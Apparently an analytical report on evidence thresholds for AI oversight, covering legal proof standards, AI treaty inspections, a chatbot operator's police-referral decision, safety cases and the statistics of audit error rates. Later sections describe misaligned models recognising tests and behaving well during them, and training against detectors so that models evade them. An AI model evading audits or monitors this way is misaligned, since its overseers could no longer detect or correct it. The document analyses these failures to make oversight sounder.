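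But the war is a poor example of a false positive from an inspection. The claims came mainly from national intelligence agencies, and people still dispute how far they were the real motive for the invasion. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and about two weeks before the invasion the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had raised no false alarm on the nuclear question, so a lower false-positive rate in those inspections could not have prevented the war.

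## How strong should the evidence be before each kind of response?

How much evidence a finding needs depends on what someone plans to do about it. Courts already work this way, and their standards of proof are the same kind of threshold as a detector's. In August 1997, by contrast, American diplomats protested to Moscow on evidence that justified, at most, a few more weeks of seismic analysis.

### Legal standards as thresholds

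In most civil cases in the United States, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil measures, such as confining a person in a psychiatric hospital, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

John Kaplan, a law professor, applied decision theory to these standards in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). His formula for when to convict a defendant is the same as the formula for setting a detector's threshold, with a wrongful conviction as the false positive and a wrongful acquittal as the false negative. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the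 probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

Judges rarely put numbers on standards of proof. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues on a federal court in New York to do so, and most of them answered. The last column gives the relative harm of false positives and false negatives that each answer implies.

| Standard | Probability, according to the judges | A wrongful finding against someone is as bad as |
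|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Just over 50% | 1 wrongful finding in their favour |
| Clear and convincing | 60–75% | 1.5 to 3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 76–95% | 3 to 19 |

Blackstone's ratio compares how bad the two kinds of error are, but people often read it as a ratio of how many of each there should be. These ratios can differ widely because the number of errors also depends on the base rate and the quality of the test. The treaty inspector in the worked example treats a false accusation as ten times as bad as a miss, yet makes about 41 misses for every false accusation.

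The law also requires different amounts of evidence for different responses to the same suspicion. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but they need probable cause for an arrest, and a prosecutor needs far more for a conviction. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 another jury, which heard much of the same evidence, held him liable for the deaths. Both verdicts could have been right, because the first trial could have sent him to prison and so required stronger proof than the second, which could only cost him money.

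### How a proof rule changes behaviour

Louis Kaplow, another law professor, objects in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that this kind of calculation ignores how the proof rule itself affects who ends up in court. If courts require less evidence, fewer people commit harmful acts, but more people avoid harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Kaplow argues that the best rule depends on these two effects and may have little to do with how probable guilt is in the case at hand.

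Requiring a fixed probability of a violation before accusing a state can even weaken deterrence. Suppose 10% of states cheat on a treaty, and the inspector accuses a state when the probability of a violation reaches 91%. In the worked example, this catches half of all violations. If this deters most cheats, so that only 1% of states still cheat, the score that used to indicate a 91% probability now indicates 48%. An inspector who still required 91% would need a higher score and would catch only 21% of violations. By the deterrence formula, inspections would then deter only states that would lose at least 3.7 times as much from an accusation as they hoped to gain by cheating, so cheating could increase again.

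Kaplow's objection applies mainly to punishment. Kaplan's formula works well for deciding whether to give a suspicious model a second test, because the aim is to deal with that model and hardly anyone changes their behaviour in anticipation of the test. When the aim is to deter others, it is better to announce beforehand which test result will bring a penalty, and to keep to that rule even after cheating becomes rare.

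A strict rule can discourage harmless acts, including inspection itself. If developers had to cancel a release after every high probe reading, they might stop using probes.

A detector therefore shouldn't have a single standard of evidence attached to it. Its job is to supply a probability, and each response to that probability has its own threshold. Let H be the harm a response does if the case is harmless, and B the good it does if the case is bad. The response is better than doing nothing when

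p ≥ H / (H + B)

If the posterior probability of a bad case is 20%, a response is worthwhile when it does at least four times as much good in a bad case as harm in a harmless one. A response that developers or states can reverse usually does little harm in a harmless case, so it needs less evidence.

### One ambiguous finding under a treaty

An appendix to the treaty report by Baker and colleagues lists what an inspector could do when the evidence doesn't settle whether a state has complied. The mildest response is to ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from the parties. The next is a focused investigation, which might check more chips, data centres or employees at the suspicious site than routine inspections do.

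The inspector could then ask for more intrusive checks. A compliance test that normally reveals only "yes" or "no" might output more detail, or people might examine declarations that only software had processed before. At the extreme, inspectors would read the state's code and see its secrets. The inspector could also demand a precautionary pause, in which the state switches off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. The last response in the appendix is partial penalties.

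Suppose inspectors estimate a 20% chance of a violation. The table's figures for harm and benefit are invented, except those for a full penalty, which follow the earlier assumption that a false accusation is as bad as ten misses.

| Response | Harm if the state complied | Benefit if it violated | Better than nothing above | Expected gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 1 | 50 | 2% | 9 |
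| Focused investigation | 10 | 190 | 5% | 30 |
| More intrusive checks | 50 | 250 | 17% | 10 |
| Precautionary pause | 300 | 450 | 40% | −150 |
| Full penalty | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% | −7,800 |

Three of the responses pass their thresholds at 20%, but the harshest isn't necessarily the right one. Moving from a focused investigation to intrusive checks adds 60 units of benefit and 40 of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. With these figures, the inspectors should ask for clarification between 2% and 6%, and investigate between 6% and 40%.

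The investigation will also change the probability of a violation. If it confirms 80% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false suspicions, there is a one-in-five chance that the probability rises from 20% to 80%, and a four-in-five chance that it falls to 5%. A pause is the best response in the table at 80%, although a full penalty is still premature. If the probability falls to 5%, the inspectors can go back to asking questions.

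Urgency can justify skipping steps. If the suspected training run would finish within days, and the state could then copy the model, a pause might be worth 2,000 units instead of 450. The threshold for a pause would then fall to 13%, and a pause would be the best response even at 20%. But a pause stops only the data centres that inspectors know about, and Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because of its economic cost.

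This formula can't justify even a small penalty when the probability of a violation is 20%, because halving a penalty roughly halves both H and B and so leaves the threshold at 91%. Baker and colleagues justify partial penalties as a deterrent, because a state might otherwise split one large violation into many ambiguous ones and never face a penalty. But if the 20% estimate is accurate, four out of five states penalized at that level will be innocent.

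Inspectors could instead combine evidence from several findings. Two more findings, each four times as likely to come from a violator as from a compliant state, would raise a 20% probability of violation to 80% if the findings were independent. They often won't be, because one harmless quirk can cause the same anomaly every month. Partial penalties seem easier to defend for things a state can avoid, such as losing records or refusing access, which a treaty could define as separate breaches.

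### What innocent anomalies would AI inspections produce?

Inspectors can check a declaration by running the declared model again on stored inputs and comparing the outputs. An honest state can fail this test because the same model doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Baker and colleagues identify six causes and a remedy for each.

| Cause of a mismatch | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software chooses words partly at random | Record the starting values of the random number generator |
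| Some models route an input to different components depending on the other inputs processed with it | Repeat the whole batch, not a single input |
| Computers round off sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total | Convert the weights to whole numbers |
| Numbers that exceed the permitted range can also make the order matter | Use a form of overflow in which order makes no difference |
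| The two sides round in different ways | Agree on one rounding procedure |
| A chip makes an error, for instance because of a cosmic ray | Repeat the calculation |

Hardware errors are rare, but an honest data centre running 100,000 chips for a month could still have about two memory errors. Those chips would run for a total of 72 million hours, and the higher of two estimates that Baker and colleagues cite is about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation.

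The remedies make a mismatch stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose 1% of declarations are false and every false one fails to reproduce. If 5% of honest runs also fail, the chance that a mismatch reflects a violation is only 17%. If the remedies cut that failure rate to 0.05%, the chance rises to 95%. A treaty should therefore require reproducible software from the start, even though it may run more slowly, so that inspectors don't spend much of their time investigating mismatches caused by rounding errors.

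Another check compares the computing a state has declared with what its chips could have done, which inspectors estimate from measurements such as power use. An honest state may use its chips less efficiently than inspectors assume. If inspectors assume that 50% of the chips' theoretical capacity went into useful work and the true figure was 40%, a fifth of the computing will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume an efficiency achievable in practice and help the state reach it. Weather simulations and other work unrelated to AI can also run on these chips and need separate checks. Rewards for whistleblowers may also cause false alarms by tempting some employees to invent violations. Paying only for allegations that someone else can confirm would reduce that risk.

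### Who should decide to inspect?

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing. A joint technical body would compare usage records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two didn't match. The countries would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, from closer inspection to losing access to each other's markets.

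Agreeing on a standard in advance stops governments from changing it to suit the suspect, but it can't make the standard purely scientific. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismologists. The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

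Someone also has to report a breach. Many treaties allow one state to demand an inspection of another, but in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states don't use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose a monitoring network that would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data could trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation.

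The main argument against automatic triggers is that many anomalies would be innocent. If a network checked 500 data centres every week with a 1% false-positive rate, it would trigger about 260 needless inspections a year. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has only about 100 inspectors. A state could also learn the trigger and stay just below it, or set it off repeatedly to exhaust the inspectors. Each visit might expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Daley expects states to restrict access for fear of this, which leaves more doubt and leads to demands for more access.

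The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires 30 votes from a council of 51 states to approve an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it. This lets an inspection proceed on much weaker evidence than the test ban rule does, though one state still has to request it.

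Automatic triggers make sense for the mildest responses. If every anomaly above a published level led to a written question, and an unsatisfactory answer led to a visit, neither step would be an accusation, so a false alarm would do less harm to a compliant state and less evidence would be needed. Automatic triggers may also avoid human error, as in the Kara Sea case, where the computers had the right location but the officials' alert gave the wrong one. If penalties were automatic, however, a faulty sensor or a wrong assumption could lead to the punishment of an innocent state. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

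### Blocking, banning and calling the police

A chatbot's operator can also respond to a dangerous user in several ways. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent misuse. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

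The system flagged the account and reviewers confirmed that it broke the rules, so the detector did not miss this case. About a dozen employees then debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper citing the Wall Street Journal. The leaders decided against it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the activity fell below the "higher threshold" for a referral to police.

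Reports differ on what that threshold was. The Standard gives it as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* gives it as "credible and imminent". The second version is much stricter because it excludes a credible plan for an attack months away.

Waiting for a plan to become imminent makes sense if someone can keep watching. After a ban, the company can no longer see what the person writes, unless they come back unnoticed. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had named her. Banning her would have done little harm if OpenAI had misjudged her, but it gave little protection against an attack.

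If reviewers thought there was a 20% chance that a user was planning a massacre, they should call the police. The difficult cases involve much lower probabilities. Suppose an attack would kill eight people, each life is valued at $10 million, and a referral to the police would prevent one attack in ten. Referring a user who is planning an attack then does $8 million of good on average. If a mistaken referral does $10,000 of harm, a referral is justified when the probability of a planned attack is above about 1 in 800, far lower than most people would require before calling a threat credible.

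That calculation considers each mistaken referral separately, but police who received hundreds of reports for each real attacker would struggle to investigate them all. A reporting rule also changes what people write, as one would expect from Kaplow's argument. Dangerous users may move to models that nobody monitors, and people who have violent thoughts but no plans may stop discussing those thoughts, even when a conversation would have helped. If these effects brought the harm of each mistaken referral to $1 million, the threshold would be 11%.

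Police may know things the company doesn't. Suppose the probability of an attack is 1% based on the messages alone, and the police have a type of record on the person that is 20 times as common among attackers as among other people. If the messages and the record are independent evidence, the probability rises to 17%. A referral can therefore be worthwhile on evidence far too weak for an arrest, provided the police treat it as a reason to check their records rather than as a finding of guilt.

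OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting accounts after the attack. Within about two weeks, it said it would report the same account under its changed policy, according to the news story *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW, a German broadcaster.

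One terrible outcome isn't enough to show where the threshold for referral should have been. We would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without referring them to the police, and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. Nobody outside the company has the first number, and the company may not know the second. No one can say whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February.

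### Should a regulator prove danger, or a developer prove safety?

Suppose the evidence indicates a 20% probability that a new model is misaligned. Whether its developer may go ahead depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must show.

| Rule | Stops the model if the probability of misalignment is | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator must show that danger is more likely than not | Above 50% | Goes ahead |
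| A regulator must show danger by clear and convincing evidence | Above about 75% | Goes ahead |
| The developer must show that safety is more likely than not | 50% or more | Goes ahead |
| The developer must be 99% sure of safety | More than 1% | Stops |

The first and third rules are almost the same, so shifting the burden of proof to the developer changes little unless the standard is also high. The burden matters more when evidence is missing. A regulator that has to prove danger gets no evidence from a developer that runs no tests, whereas a developer that has to prove safety must run the tests or stop. Under American law, for example, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while the government generally has to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe to remove it from the market.

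Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger within 72 hours, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

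The alternative is for the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this practice to older safety-critical industries. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of such arguments for AI and wrote that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

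OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines also call for an alert system that can pause a run automatically, and for limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader process in which a model needs one safety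 review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

The incident of September 20, when a model in training reached a public chatbot, shows how much it can matter who bears the burden of proof. No regulator could have persuaded a judge that a few harmless questions threatened $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI's safety case no longer held, so the company had reason to stop without proving that anything dangerous would happen. Its 30-minute rule for urgent alerts likewise puts the burden on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol model use tools.

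The obvious objection is that nobody can yet prove a model is aligned. Current lie detectors fall well short of what the auditor in the worked example would need to clear a model. Requiring developers to meet that standard with audits alone would be close to a ban.

A safety case can rest on other evidence, however. In training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's aims, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It has to show that even a misaligned model could do little harm, which engineers can test by having other models try to escape the sandboxes. Showing this becomes harder as the model gains access to more tools and people, so the evidence of alignment has to improve at each stage.

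Late in 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules that put more of the burden on developers. OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability, but did not say how to enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. These requirements are much more demanding than the draft bill's test of imminent danger.

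Amodei's outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. The wait would apply to every such model, so it would require no evidence against any of them. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which would rule out such systems regardless of the safety case for them.

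The developer should bear the burden of proof for training and internal use, because it holds the model, the logs and the test results, and because a pause to gather better evidence is reversible. A government should need much stronger evidence to ban a model permanently than to suspend it for two weeks. The draft bill, as reported, does not make this distinction.

The burden also means little if the developer decides whether its own evidence is sufficient, as OpenAI does through its advisory group and board committee. The draft bill would use outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have some reason to find the evidence sufficient.

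## Can a required error rate be proved, or reached by combining checks?

A developer can prove that a misuse filter rarely blocks harmless requests by testing it on millions of them. There are still far too few known misaligned models to prove that an alignment audit rarely misses them. Combining checks can lower the miss rate, but only if the checks don't all fail on the same models.

### How large a test does a low error rate need?

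Suppose a detector has an error rate of p and judges n independent cases. It makes no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. If this probability is 5% or less, an inspector who sees a perfect result can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Setting the probability to 5% gives the number of cases needed:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If no errors occur in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

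| Claim | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| A filter blocks fewer than 0.05% of harmless exchanges | 5,990 harmless exchanges |
| A treaty test flags fewer than 0.13% of compliant declarations | 2,303 compliant declarations |
| An audit misses fewer than 1% of misaligned models | 299 misaligned models |
| An audit misses fewer than 0.12% of misaligned models, as in the worked example | 2,495 misaligned models |

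These numbers are minimums. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection by laser sensors, points out that any error raises the number of cases needed. With one error, ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 cases instead of 299. A detector that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error.

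False positives in a misuse filter are easy to measure. A service with 100 million exchanges a day handles 6,000 in about five seconds. Staff only have to read the exchanges that the filter flags, since the others can't be false positives. If they ran the filter over a million exchanges and found 500 false flags, they would know the false-positive rate to within about 10% of its true value.

The same filter's misses are much harder to measure. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, staff would have to read about 30 million exchanges to find 300 harmful ones, so developers pay red-teamers to attack the filter instead. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. The 198,000 red-team queries in Anthropic's test of its latest filter therefore amount to far fewer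 independent trials.

A developer may not be able to find enough misaligned models to prove a required false-negative rate. If 1% of models are misaligned, the developer would have to audit 30,000 models to find 300 misaligned ones, which would take 3,000 years at ten models a year. The developer would also need some other reliable way to tell which models were misaligned.

Researchers use model organisms instead, but there aren't many of those either. An auditor who caught all 56 of the flawed models made by Sheshadri and colleagues could claim a miss rate below 5.2%. Catching all 13 organisms made by Cooney and colleagues would only rule out a miss rate above 21%, or above 35% if each of the seven types of organism counts as one independent case.

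A laboratory could produce hundreds of organisms automatically, but an auditor learns little from each additional organism that resembles the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose a laboratory makes 300 organisms from ten recipes, 30 from each. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 77 independent organisms, and if it is 0.5, about 19. Kaur describes the correction as approximate, but adding recipes clearly helps more than making more organisms from the same recipes.

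### What can an inspector conclude from a perfect result?

When bad cases are very rare, even a large trial with no errors can leave it unclear how likely a flagged case is to be bad. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. The table shows how likely a positive result is to be correct, assuming the test catches every real case. The last row applies the rule of three.

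| True false-positive rate | Chance that a positive result is correct |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| 1 in 13,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 in 13,000, the 95% upper bound | 1.7% |

The miss rate matters much less here. If the test caught only 90% of real cases, the 4.9% would fall to 4.5%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in later calculations can backfire, even though it may seem cautious. An inspector who assumed the highest plausible false-positive rate would dismiss almost every flag, which is reckless if a miss would be a catastrophe. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the error rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision. That is sound advice for a medical test with a long record, but so little is known about alignment audits that two reasonable people could start from very different estimates.

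The amount of evidence needed also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Before testing, the regulator thinks the model is equally likely to do harm in 1% of trials, which would be unsafe, or in 0.5%, which would be acceptable. The model would need to complete 915 trials without doing harm before release. If both possible rates were a hundred times lower, it would need to complete 92,097. Kaur concludes that existing public tests are large enough to provide useful evidence about common harms, but far too small for rare ones.

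### Four ways a large test can mislead

Some of the test data may be mislabelled. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS, their training set for deception probes, are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. This estimate itself relies on the judgement of another AI model, Claude Fable 5.

If a test set had the same share of wrong labels, about 44 of 6,000 transcripts labeled honest would contain lies. A perfect detector would flag all 44 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74%, about 15 times the 0.05% limit. It would probably fail a test for misses too, since there is an 89% chance that at least one of 300 transcripts labeled as lies is honest. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar limit for automatic grading, where a test cannot establish an error rate below the grader's own false-positive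 rate.

People could recheck the few cases in which the detector and the label disagree. This works well for harmful requests, which a reader can usually recognise. It works less well for deception because, as the blog post *Misalignment classifiers* points out, the same wrong answer can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another.

Hollinsworth and colleagues met this problem with the model organism that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Their probe did poorly on the model's denials, but its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees the example, in which case the probe's apparent misses were errors in the labels.

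Model organisms may also differ from naturally misaligned models. Those in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, got their flaws from training on small datasets. A detector's miss rate on these organisms applies to other models only if those models share the features the detector relies on. Suppose 90% of naturally misaligned models share them, and the detector misses 1% of that group and 50% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 5.9%, and testing it on more organisms of the same kind would not reveal this.

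A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, because it can pass all of them. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model shows no harmful behaviour in one campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it shows none in five independent campaigns, they fall by a factor of about 59,000.

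Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model recognises all five campaigns as tests and behaves well in them. An unsafe model then passes all five about 50% of the time and an acceptable one 59% of the time, so passing lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by only 15%. More tests of the same kind would add no useful evidence. A developer can measure a campaign's success rate on a model organism, but the figure will be too high if the organism is worse than the real model at recognising tests. Probes may not help either if the hidden goal is inactive during the test, as seemed to happen when the organism that steered business customers talked to a free user.

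AUROC figures can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates, as the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* showed. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad cases at these rates. Suppose one detector scores 80% of bad cases higher than any harmless case and scores the other 20% as if they were harmless. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it catches 80% of bad cases at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A detector with the same AUROC but normally distributed scores catches only 10% at that rate.

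Measuring performance at such low rates also takes many harmless cases. A tester who wants a 1% false-positive rate and has 1,000 harmless cases would set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, but the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. For a 0.1% rate, the threshold would depend on a single case, and the true rate could be from almost zero to 0.37%.

### What happens when developers train against a detector?

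An error rate describes how a detector performs on a particular population of models. If developers change their training so that more models pass, the population changes and the old rate may no longer apply.

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Matt MacDermott gives the example of a developer who has many ideas for training an aligned model, only 10% of which work. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

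Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models and uses the test only at the end. 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned. A developer that discarded each failure and tried another idea would need five or six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

Suppose the developer also uses the test during training and penalises models for failing it. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, so a misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass. Training will probably find that change instead of making the model aligned. Almost all 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes is about 10% likely to be aligned. The miss rate has risen from 10% to nearly 100%, even though the test is the same.

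The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would go, as MacDermott acknowledges. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, argues that training on a test can sometimes help. An early model may be too weak to fake a good answer, so rewarding good answers at that stage might give it better values that last. The test would then be less informative, but more of the models would be aligned.

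The required size of that benefit follows from Bayes' rule. When the developer uses the test only at the end, the prior odds of alignment are 1 to 9 and a pass multiplies them by nine, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test made a pass worthless as evidence, the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match that. If a pass still tripled the odds, raising the share to 25% would be enough.

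Using the test only at the end can also be less reliable than it looks, because training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, an idea still has a 10% chance of working. But a developer that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned one only 18% of the time, because if none of the ideas work, it will continue until a misaligned model passes. Auditors should ask how many earlier versions failed, and developers should keep at least one good check entirely out of training.

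Training a model can change a detector's error rate even when the training doesn't involve the detector. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models with reinforcement learning without using their detector, a probe, as a target. On material outside the training domain, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. An auditor would therefore have to remeasure a probe's error rates after each substantial round of training.

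### Combining two checks

Suppose an inspector has two checks with independent errors, each with a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate. If the inspector flags every case that either check flags, a harmless case avoids a flag only when both checks pass it, so the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A bad case gets through only when both checks miss it, so the miss rate falls to 0.2², or 4%.

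The inspector could instead flag a case only if both checks flag it. The false-positive rate then falls to 0.05², or 0.25%, but the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Which rule is better depends on the use. The next table gives the expected cost per 100 cases, using the base rates and cost ratios from the earlier worked example. One unit is the cost of one false positive for the audit and the filter, and the cost of one miss for the treaty.

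| Rule | False positives | Misses | Audit | Misuse filter | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 99 | 100 | 900 |
| Use one check | 5% | 20% | 2,005 | 7.0 | 47 |
| Flag on either | 9.75% | 4% | 410 | 10.2 | 88 |
| Flag only on both | 0.25% | 36% | 3,600 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

The misuse filter and the treaty inspection work best when both checks must find a problem before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's two-stage filter works broadly this way, as does a treaty inspector who investigates an anomaly before accusing anyone. Leaving deterrence aside, a treaty inspector with only one of these checks would do better not to inspect at all.

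For the audit, flagging a model when either check flags it is far better than requiring both, but still worse than flagging every model. When a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives, two such checks are too weak to clear a model. A third independent check would be just enough. If the auditor cleared only models that passed all three, the miss rate would be 0.8% and the total harm from errors would fall to the equivalent of 94 false positives.

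An inspector who has the scores can do better by combining them than by combining flags. With two independent copies of the worked example's detector, adding their scores raises the separation between bad and harmless cases from 3 standard deviations to about 4.2. At the best threshold, the auditor would then flag 15% of aligned models instead of 52%, and miss 0.07% of misaligned ones instead of 0.12%.

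### Checks that fail together

These gains shrink if the two checks tend to make errors on the same cases. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both miss a bad case is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, and the chance that both flag a harmless one is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Flag on either: false positives | Flag on either: misses | Flag only on both: false positives | Flag only on both: misses |
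|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% | 4% | 0.25% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 8% | 1.4% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 12% | 2.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, requiring both checks to raise a flag produces about ten times as many false positives as it would if the checks were independent, and at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing.

Checks become correlated when they share a blind spot. Suppose 15% of misaligned models behave perfectly during tests, so neither of two checks can detect them. Each check misses 20% of misaligned models overall, and the checks are independent on the remaining 85%. Flagging a model when either check detects a problem then misses 15.3% of misaligned models, compared with 4% if the checks were fully independent. Adding more checks of the same kind could not bring the miss rate below 15%.

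Two probes trained on the same examples of deception may miss the same cases. A probe and a text monitor use different evidence, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses. But if both are applied to the same test conversations, they may both fail when the model recognises the test. False positives can also be correlated, because one harmless quirk may set off several checks.

Combining checks doesn't by itself get around the shortage of misaligned models. An auditor can show that a check misses fewer than 10% of misaligned models by catching 29 in a row. If two checks both pass this test, multiplying their miss rates gives a combined rate below 1%, but only if the checks' misses are independent, which 29 models can't establish. If the two checks share a blind spot that covers 5% of misaligned models, there is still about a 23% chance that none of the 29 fall into it. To show a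 combined miss rate below 1% directly, the auditor again needs about 300 misaligned models.

### Violators who choose their route

Adding checks helps most when a violator has to get past all of them, but under a treaty, a state may be able to choose which one to face. Baker and colleagues divide verifying an AI treaty into four tasks, each aimed at a different way of cheating. The detection probabilities in the table are invented.

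| Way of cheating | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Giving a false account of how a declared model was trained or used | 95% |
| Declaring a model honestly, although it breaks the rules | 90% |
| Running undeclared work in a declared data centre | 90% |
| Using a hidden data centre | 30% |

A state that wants to avoid detection will use a hidden data centre, so the treaty's real detection probability is 30%, rather than the 76% average for a state that chose its method of cheating at random. Improving model inspection from 90% to 99% would not change this. The IAEA's high detection goals gave little protection in Iraq for the same reason.

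If there are no false accusations, the deterrence formula implies that a 30% chance of detection deters only states that would lose at least 2.3 times as much from an accusation as they hope to gain.

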